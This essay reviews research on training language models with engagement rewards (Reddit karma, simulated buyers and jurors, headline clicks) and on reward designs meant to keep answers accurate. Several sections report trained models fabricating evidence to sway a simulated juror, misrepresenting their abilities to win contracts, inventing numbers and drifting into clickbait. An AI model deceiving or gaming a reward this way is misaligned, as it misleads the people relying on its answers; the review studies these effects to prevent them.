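The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o had to judge whether a pitch would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize" unfair or deceptive conduct, which seems a poor test of whether the pitch itself was deceptive. For Qwen, misrepresentation rose by 57% with rejection fine-tuning, from about 9 pitches to about 15. The model's win rate hardly changed, so the rise, if it is real, didn't come from getting better at selling.

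The paper also reports a strong correlation between performance and harmful behaviour in eight of ten cases. But it used only two training methods, so each case has only two trained models to compare with the untrained one. Two or three points often lie near a straight line by chance.

### Has anyone repeated it?

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) cites the result and describes a related experiment by Ying and colleagues, in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after each round of reflection. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

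Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) ran the most similar later test of training in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and rewarded them for shifting a simulated juror's belief towards conviction. With a sceptical juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In absolute terms, that is a far larger increase than El and Zou found.

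Several differences could explain the gap. Wei and colleagues trained their model over 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, in which it kept producing new arguments and being rewarded for them, while El and Zou's models made a single pass through a fixed set of winning posts. The prosecutor also had only a short list of evidence and three turns to persuade a juror whose belief in guilt started at 10%. A model writing social media posts has a whole news article to draw on and only has to beat one other post. When the same prosecutors trained against a neutral juror, 73% of their trials contained false information by the end, compared with nearly all against the sceptical juror. Models seem to be more likely to invent information when the true material is less adequate for the task.

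### Rewarding upvotes

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) used reactions from real people on the discussion site Reddit, where a comment's karma is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. They wanted to teach models to sense when a conversation calls for humour, sympathy or restraint, and thought that karma would reflect this skill.

The researchers collected about 400,000 comments from 14,000 Reddit communities. They compared each comment's score with the score of its parent, the comment it replied to, because comments get more votes in popular communities. A reply counted as rewarding if it had at least 40% of its parent's score, so a reply to a comment with 100 points needed at least 40. They trained a reward model with about a billion parameters to predict this label, and it was right 71% of the time.

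The researchers then used the reward model to train six other models (one from Meta's LLaMA family, two called Falcon and three called Pythia). One version of each model practised on ordinary chatbot conversations and another on Reddit discussions, and the same reward model scored the answers of both. The chatbot versions never saw any Reddit text, so any Reddit influence on them had to come through the reward. Research on "brain rot", by contrast, trains models to imitate viral posts, so it concerns training data rather than rewards.

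They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. Higher scores, meaning less negative ones, are better.

| Model | Before training | Rewarded on ordinary chats | Rewarded on Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon-7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| LLaMA-8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia-70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
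| Pythia-1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

All six models became less factual when trained on ordinary chats. Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward itself conflicts with accuracy, and that noisy Reddit text isn't the cause. They write in their abstract that factuality fell "across all conditions", but in their table all three Pythia models became more factual when trained on Reddit discussions, two of them by a large margin.

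These improvements may not be real either. Pythia-70M and Pythia-1B started nearly six points apart but ended with almost identical scores, −5.435 and −5.436, even though Pythia-1B is about 14 times the size. The close match is suspicious. Perhaps training damaged both models so that they responded to every question with much the same text, and that text happened to score well.

It is hard to say more because the paper doesn't explain the units. TruthfulQA results are usually percentages, which can't be negative. The scores might be logarithms of the probability that the model gives to a true answer. If so, a model that had only changed its style could give all the reference answers a lower probability, including the false ones, and its score would fall even if it were just as truthful. The scores might also compare how closely the model's answer resembles true and false reference answers,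 in which case a fall would be better evidence of a problem. Without knowing which, we can't convert the 13-point drop into a number of wrong answers.

### Was it the upvotes?

Scott and Roberts tested whether the models had forgotten things during training. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by no more than three percentage points. Falcon-7B went from 65.3% to 64.3% after training on ordinary chats and to 62.3% after training on Reddit discussions. This makes large-scale forgetting unlikely in the stronger models. The test can't show whether the Pythia models forgot anything, because they scored between 20% and 25% before this training, no better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

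The experiment also lacks a control to show whether the upvotes caused the drop. Scott and Roberts could have trained the same models on the same chats with a different reward, such as one for clarity, or with random scores. If truthfulness had fallen just as much, the cause would be the training procedure rather than Reddit users' preferences. Ibrahim and colleagues used their cold models to rule out this kind of explanation in their study of warmth. Scott and Roberts also didn't check whether highly rated Reddit comments were less accurate than others, which would have tested their explanation more directly.

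If upvotes did reduce truthfulness, flattery doesn't seem to be the reason. When the models were trained on ordinary chats, sycophancy and toxicity scores both fell in five of the six. The exception was LLaMA-8B, and the researchers advise caution about its results because it was the only model from the same family as the reward model. Reddit users readily correct one another, so their votes may discourage flattery even if they do little to improve accuracy.

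The benefits were small. On a test of recognising humour, where guessing would get about half the answers right, Falcon-1B improved from 49.8% to 51.4% on ordinary chats and 52.7% on Reddit discussions. The largest gain for any model was about three points. An experiment in which a model became noticeably more fun would help show whether a fun model has to be less truthful.

Scott and Roberts built a second reward model that also used each comment's community and posting time. It predicted karma better, with accuracy and related measures rising by 3% to 4%, but Falcon-1B got worse when they trained it on this reward. Its toxicity score rose from 0.058 to 0.100, while the first reward model had reduced it to 0.041, and its sycophancy rose too. This reward was worse for training because a comment's community and posting time help to predict its score but have nothing to do with its quality.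 Han and colleagues' predictor of hearts also forecast reactions well but was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

### Comparing the experiments

These experiments differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| Study | Source of the reward | Check related to accuracy | Before → after | Largest model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Classifier trained on much-commented headlines | Word overlap with real headlines | 31.7 → 30.8 out of 100 | Small headline writer |
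| Song and colleagues | Predicted comments plus word overlap | Word overlap, relevance votes | 30.3 → 29.5 out of 100 | Small headline writer |
| El and Zou, posts | 20 readers played by GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o looking for new numbers | Qwen 1.7% → 4.8%; Llama 7.8% → 5.5% | 8 billion parameters |
| Scott and Roberts | Predicted Reddit karma | TruthfulQA, units unexplained | LLaMA-8B −23.0 → −36.2 | 8 billion parameters |
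| Wei and colleagues | A simulated juror's belief | A model comparing claims with the evidence | About 1 → more than 6 inventions per trial | 14 billion parameters |

No row shows the share of claims that are true. Xu's and Song's figures measure how closely one headline resembles another. The counts by El and Zou and by Wei and colleagues can rise just because a model makes more claims.

Model size matters because a larger model usually knows more and is better at following an instruction to stick to an article, but it may also be better at finding whatever the reward favours. None of the models in the table is close in size to those that companies now offer the public, so the percentages are a poor guide to what would happen with a leading chatbot. Rewarding engagement could still make a leading chatbot less accurate in the same way.

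### How well simulated readers stand in for real ones

El and Zou checked one part of their simulation, the customers, against real people. They showed people 49 pairs of product descriptions, each with one from the untrained model and one from the trained model, and asked which made them more likely to buy. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 925 choices from 38 people. These people preferred the trained model's description 56.2% of the time, compared with 55.9% for the simulated customers.

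This result is encouraging but less precise than it looks. The researchers treated the 925 choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them and 19 people judged each pair, so one badly written description could affect 19 choices. The test also covered only sales. Nobody checked whether real people preferred the trained models' social media posts, or would have kept that preference after learning that a number was invented.

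Asking a model to play several different people may make it worse at predicting what readers prefer. In *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, Maiorano (2026) had two models rate headlines from Upworthy's A/B tests, either as a fixed panel of ten people with different demographic profiles or as a generic reader. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked the winning headline 39% of the time as the panel and 55% as the generic reader. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked it 42% of the time as the panel and 62% as the generic reader.

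Maiorano warns that the 190 tests were a selected sample and that the results apply to this particular panel. The results still suggest that adding more people to a simulation doesn't necessarily make it more realistic. El and Zou's 20 readers were all GPT-4o-mini with different instructions, so they probably shared many of its preferences. El and Zou acknowledge that the simulated audience may favour posts that match its own style.

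A company with enough traffic can use real readers instead of simulated ones. Meta used a reward model to train AdLlama, a model that writes advertisements, and ran A/B tests, according to *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Real readers have tastes that a simulation may miss, but a person scrolling past an advertisement can't check its claims any better than GPT-4o-mini can.

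### How well models judge accuracy

Using a model as the judge causes different problems. When an error is rare, even a good judge can make mistakes as large as the effect being measured. Qwen's rate of invented numbers rose by about three posts in every hundred. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one post in a hundred and missed an invented number in another, those two mistakes would be large compared with the increase. They would partly cancel out if GPT-4o made them equally often before and after training. But training changes how a model writes, and a judge may check some styles less accurately.

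El and Zou compared GPT-4o's verdicts on whether posts contained disinformation with a person's verdicts on 20 examples, and the two agreed on 18. This shows that GPT-4o was judging roughly as it should, but 20 examples are far too few to detect an error rate of one or two in a hundred. GPT-4o did worse at identifying posts that encouraged dangerous behaviour, missing four of the ten that the person had identified.

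Wei and colleagues made checking easier by giving the prosecutor a fixed list of evidence and counting any factual claim from outside it as a fabrication. The same model, Qwen3.5-35B, played the juror and later searched the arguments for fabrications. Arguments that contained false information tended to go with larger shifts in the juror's belief, after adjustment for how strong each case was. Yet when the model's task was to look for fabrications, it identified more than six in a typical trial. The prosecutor's reward depended on how convinced the juror was, not on what the model could find by checking.

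## Rewards designed to keep answers both engaging and accurate

An obvious remedy for inventions like the prosecutors' is to check answers for accuracy during training and include the result in the reward. Developers can combine this check with an engagement reward in three main ways.

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, as Meta did with helpfulness, safety and hearts. A threshold gives credit for engagement only if the answer passes an accuracy check. With separate tasks, the developer rewards accuracy on factual questions and engagement on everything else, such as stories and small talk.

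### When a striking falsehood wins

Suppose a striking false answer scores 0.9 for engagement and a plain true one scores 0.4. A perfect checker gives the false answer 0 for accuracy and the true one 1. If accuracy has weight $a$ and engagement has weight $e$, the false answer wins the weighted sum when

$$0.9e > a + 0.4e$$

which requires $e$ to be more than twice $a$. Few developers would choose such weights.

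If a weak checker gives the false answer 0.7 and the true one 0.9, the false answer wins when $0.7a + 0.9e > 0.9a + 0.4e$, or whenever $e$ is more than 0.4 times $a$. A developer who gave accuracy twice the weight of engagement would still reward the false answer more. The break-even ratio of $e$ to $a$ is the gap between the two accuracy scores divided by the gap between the two engagement scores, so the weights alone don't show which goal comes first.

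A threshold of 0.8 works better with the weak checker, because the false answer fails no matter how engaging it is. But this depends on the checker scoring accurate answers above the threshold and false ones below it.

| Accuracy scores (false answer, true answer) | Weighted sum: the false answer wins if $e/a$ is above | Threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 2 | True answer wins |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.4 | True answer wins |
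| 0.85 and 0.9 | 0.1 | False answer wins |
| 0.7 and 0.75 | 0.1 | Neither passes |

If the checker overrates the false answer at 0.85, both answers pass and the more engaging one gets the higher reward. Training makes such errors more common because it rewards the model for any answer that passes, even if it is false.

Thresholds also discourage long answers, because a model that must get everything right can improve its odds by writing less. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true, an answer with ten claims has a 60% chance of containing no errors, and one with forty has a 13% chance.

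A softer alternative is to multiply the two scores. With the perfect checker, the false answer gets 0 and the true one gets 0.4. With the weak checker, the false answer gets 0.63 and the true one gets 0.36, so multiplying also needs a good checker. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares multiplication with hard thresholds, though its goals are quality and brevity rather than engagement and accuracy. Hard thresholds did worse and made answers too short.

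Rewarding engagement on some tasks and accuracy on others avoids a trade-off between the two within a single answer. But habits learned on one task can carry over to another. For example, models trained on warm conversations made more mistakes in trivia. Some requests also call for answers that are both engaging and accurate, such as a request for five amazing facts about octopuses.

The best-known design of this type is FLAME, which Lin and colleagues published in 2024. It ranks answers to factual prompts by the share of their claims that are supported, and answers to other prompts by how well they follow instructions. Amatya, Setty and colleagues rebuilt it in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026). They confirmed the improvement in factual accuracy, but not the claim that answers stayed as helpful. An AI judge preferred their FLAME model's answers to those of a conventionally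 trained model 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. The original judge was no longer available and Lin's team had never released its reward models, so Amatya's team used substitutes, which may explain some of the gap.

### Rewarding precision and detail together

The simplest accuracy reward is precision, the share of an answer's claims that a checker can support. A model can raise it by making one safe claim and stopping. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, therefore rewarded three things at once:

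$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu R$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims in the answer, $F$ is the number that web searches support, and $R$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the untrained model's answer and 0 otherwise. The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with several pairs of weights, then tested it on six sets of factual questions. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's.

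| Weights for detail (λ) and preference (μ) | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| 0 and 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 and 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| 0 and 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 and 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

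The model with the best precision had the worst win rate because it padded its answers with true statements that didn't address the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then recited facts about immigration law. Adding a small weight on preference to the reward mostly fixed this, raising the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% while lowering precision by only 1.6 points. Rewarding what a judge likes therefore need not make a model much less accurate if the reward also includes a direct check of the facts.

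The researchers' main model gives no weight to detail, though they also consider a weight of 0.01 on detail and 0.1 on preference reasonable. The main model still makes more supported claims than the untrained one, partly because the $+1$ in the first term slightly favours longer answers. For example, an answer with 4 of 5 claims supported scores 0.67, and one with 40 of 50 scores 0.78.

No people rated the answers, so it isn't known whether readers still liked them. GPT-4o rated them slightly better on average, but their win rate on the hardest set of questions was 47.1%. GPT-4o was also judging overall quality, which is closer to how pleasing an answer is than to how interesting it is.

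Independent support is weak so far. When Amatya and colleagues reran the method, precision on everyday factual questions rose only from 61.9% to 64.7%, and the number of supported claims fell. But they used only a tenth of the original amount of training, so their result is limited evidence about the full method. They also trained one model with each of five published methods and compared the results on the same questions. None of the methods substantially improved on the untrained model.

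### Fewer errors per claim, or fewer claims?

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the general reward for detail with a checklist for each question, listing the points a good answer should cover. They trained Qwen3-4B several times, changing only the reward. They rewarded one version only if every sentence in its answer had support, another only for covering the checklist, and a third according to a weighted sum of support (0.5), checklist coverage (0.4) and an AI judge's preference (0.1).

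The first three columns of figures average two AI judges' results on questions about a supplied document. The last column gives a rough estimate of how reliable each sentence would have to be to produce the figures in the first, if errors were independent.

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Factual sentences per answer | Checklist score | Implied support per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
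| Untrained model | 44% | 9.5 | 60% | 92% |
| Support only | 81% | 4.6 | 43% | 96% |
| Checklist only | 25% | 28.4 | 85% | 95% |
| Weighted sum | 58% | 15.4 | 75% | 97% |

With the checklist reward, far more answers contained at least one error, because the model wrote three times as many sentences as it did before training. The individual sentences seem to have been no less reliable than the untrained model's. The reward for support halved the number of factual sentences, which accounts for much of its apparent improvement, and the answers left out more of what the question called for.

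Real errors tend to cluster, so the last column is approximate. But it shows why a study of rewards needs to report errors both per claim and per answer. The per-claim rate matters to a reader who relies on one claim, and the per-answer rate matters to a reader who will repeat the whole answer.

Rewarding a model only for support can evidently make it duller, even on tasks where accuracy hardly matters. GPT-4.1 compared each model's creative writing with that of a fixed competitor. The untrained model won 21% of the time, the model rewarded only for support won 11%, and the model rewarded with the weighted sum won 29%. A second small model showed the same ordering, but with much smaller differences.

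### Zero for any error

An all-or-nothing reward doesn't have to make answers less informative. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B a reward of 1 if a checker found nothing in the answer that contradicted a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise. The reward had no term for quality, which the researchers relied on preserving by penalizing the model for drifting from its starting version.

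| Reward | False claims in long answers | Win rate on general requests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| AI judge's rating of quality | 65.4% | 55.0% |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 53.9% |

In biographies, the all-or-nothing model made 13.6 claims per answer instead of 30.0. The number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, while the number of wrong ones fell from about 21 to 5. On general requests, an AI judge rated the shorter answers about as highly as the long ones. When the penalty for drift was too weak, however, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers.

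Of the models here, the one rewarded only for an AI judge's rating of quality comes closest to a model trained on approval. Its rate of false claims rose by 3.5 percentage points, and its win rate barely changed. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 out of 10. These results fit the worry that rewarding general appeal makes models less accurate, though the effect was small and the ratings came from an AI rather than people.

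Surprising facts are often obscure, so how a checker treats claims it can't find anywhere matters a great deal for interesting answers. The all-or-nothing checker looked only for contradictions, so it would pass an invented detail too obscure for any web page to contradict. Combining it with a reward for interest could encourage unverifiable inventions. The checker that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used looked for support, so it would count an obscure true detail as an error and push the model towards widely published facts.

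### Teaching a model why headlines work

Headlines are the one area where researchers have combined these ideas with clicks from real readers. Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2026), in *Why it Works*, argue that a model trained on test results learns which headlines won but not why. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, a set of slides by Sudhir (2026), reports that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common when they trained a model in the standard way on Upworthy's A/B tests. According to *From What Works to Why It Works*, an abstract that appears to describe a later version of the same study, the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%.

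A single negative word raised Upworthy's click rate by only about 2%. Training on preferences of roughly that size gave the model a habit that no editor would tolerate and readers would presumably soon tire of.

The researchers addressed this by giving the model explanations during training. They had a language model compare small batches of winning and losing headlines and propose reasons for the difference, such as a curiosity gap or a focus on one protagonist. They tested whether each explanation improved the generated headlines across the whole training set, searched for the best combination, and trained the headline writer with it. A headline that wins by repeating "shocking" doesn't fit any of these explanations, so they limit the direction in which the model can change, while the usual penalty limits only how much it can change.

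People preferred the resulting headlines 38% of the time, compared with 31.5% for headlines from standard training. In another version of the results, the figures were 44% and about 30% for each alternative. Exaggeration and clickbait decreased and vocabulary became more varied, though the researchers had not targeted these directly. Penalising clickbait directly did not improve all the measures at once.

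These are the best results so far for making text more appealing without making it more sensational, but none of the measures assesses accuracy. A headline can have a protagonist and a curiosity gap and still misstate the article. To check for this, someone would need to compare the headlines with the articles, which the researchers had collected.

### Steering a headline as it is written

*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the headline-writing model unchanged. As the model chooses each word, one guide program raises the scores of words that add an engaging feature, such as a question, and another lowers the scores of words that make the headline look like clickbait. This is again a weighted sum, applied word by word, and an editor can change the weights without retraining anything.

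The penalty depends on a program that detects clickbait style but does not check whether the answer is true. The program's near-perfect test results are also less impressive than they seem, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the test clickbait by following the researchers' list of tactics.

The paper has five sample headlines, which are mixed, and no test with readers. With the clickbait penalty, a plain headline about a government rift over encryption policy in the Apple case became "Behind Closed Doors: The Apple Case Reveals a Deepening Divide Over Encryption Secrets". The version written without the penalty was calmer and didn't mention secrets. Another headline written with the penalty was a question about whether Harry Kane's form would bring a new era of success, and it left out the news that he had broken a personal record. The researchers conclude that the headlines written with the penalty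 are faithful to the source, but they didn't measure this.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Engagement rewards may discourage a model from admitting ignorance, since users rarely give heart reactions to refusals. A reward for correct answers also discourages it if wrong answers and "I don't know" both score zero, because a guess might be right and loses nothing if it is wrong.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for admitting ignorance and −1 for a wrong answer. It compared this with a two-level reward that gave −1 for either admitting ignorance or a wrong answer. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on a test where the model could consult retrieved documents.

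| Reward | Correct | Admitted ignorance | Wrong | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% | 53% |
| Two levels | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% | 60% |
| Three levels | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 74% |

Compared with the two-level reward, the three-level reward halved errors but lowered the share of correct answers by 3.7 points. It did less to help models answer correctly when they had no documents to consult. Averaged over four tests, correct answers fell from 32.1% to 31.0% for Llama and from 22.7% to 18.6% for a Qwen model, while wrong answers fell by much more.

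Developers can also adjust the penalty for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points, and not answering earns 0, a model with probability $p$ of being right scores $p-\lambda(1-p)$ on average by answering. That is above zero only if $p$ exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is 1, and more than about 91% sure if it is 10.

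Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained models with different penalties for wrong answers. On difficult mathematics problems, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model then declined to answer 34% of the problems. With a penalty of 1, it got 6.25% wrong and 87.6% correct. On logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made the model decline everything. Telling models about the penalty without training them on it didn't work, as eleven leading models of the time almost never declined a question, even when the prompt warned that they would lose 100 points for an error.

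An engagement reward would move these thresholds. Suppose the penalty is 1 and a confident guess earns half a point more for engagement than admitting ignorance does. An attempt is then worth $2p-1+0.5$, which is above zero whenever $p$ exceeds 25%. The model would score highest by answering many questions it would probably get wrong, even though no reader had preferred a false answer to a true one.

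### What a sound test would look like

None of these studies both rewarded a language model for holding readers' interest and counted its false claims. A company that already trains models on user reactions could afford to run that experiment.

An experiment should start by training one model several times, changing only the weight on engagement, with values such as 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Each weight needs at least three runs from different random starting points. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once and acknowledge that they therefore didn't measure the variation between runs. Another set of runs should use real engagement scores shuffled among the answers, to separate the effect of readers' tastes from that of the training procedure. Scott and Roberts's Reddit experiment lacked a control like this.

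All versions should then answer the same questions, including some that ask for a fixed number of facts, to show whether the claims had become less reliable or only more numerous. To separate content from tone, the researchers could rewrite each answer in the same neutral style, check that the facts hadn't changed, and have readers judge both the original and the rewrite. They should also report how often each model declined to answer and how many of its true claims were irrelevant.

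The checker used for the final count should not be the one that supplied the reward, since the model may have learned to make errors that checker misses. People should also verify a sample. Two members of Amatya's team independently judged 300 claims and agreed on only 78% of them. Where they agreed, the automatic checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Checking biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web searches lowered precision by about twenty points, a bigger change than any of the training methods produced. Error rates from different checkers are therefore not comparable.

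Researchers would need roughly 4,000 claims from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12% in the share of false claims. They would need more if errors cluster within answers. El and Zou's 1,024 posts, most of which had no invented number, were too few to reliably detect a change of that size.

Finally, people should rate how interesting each answer is without knowing which version of the model wrote it. A thumbs-up isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether they found the answer interesting or liked it for another reason. Some readers should know the subject well, and some should learn which claims are false before they give their rating. If readers lose interest in a striking answer once they know it is wrong, they wanted a surprising truth, and the reward favored answers that didn't have to be true.
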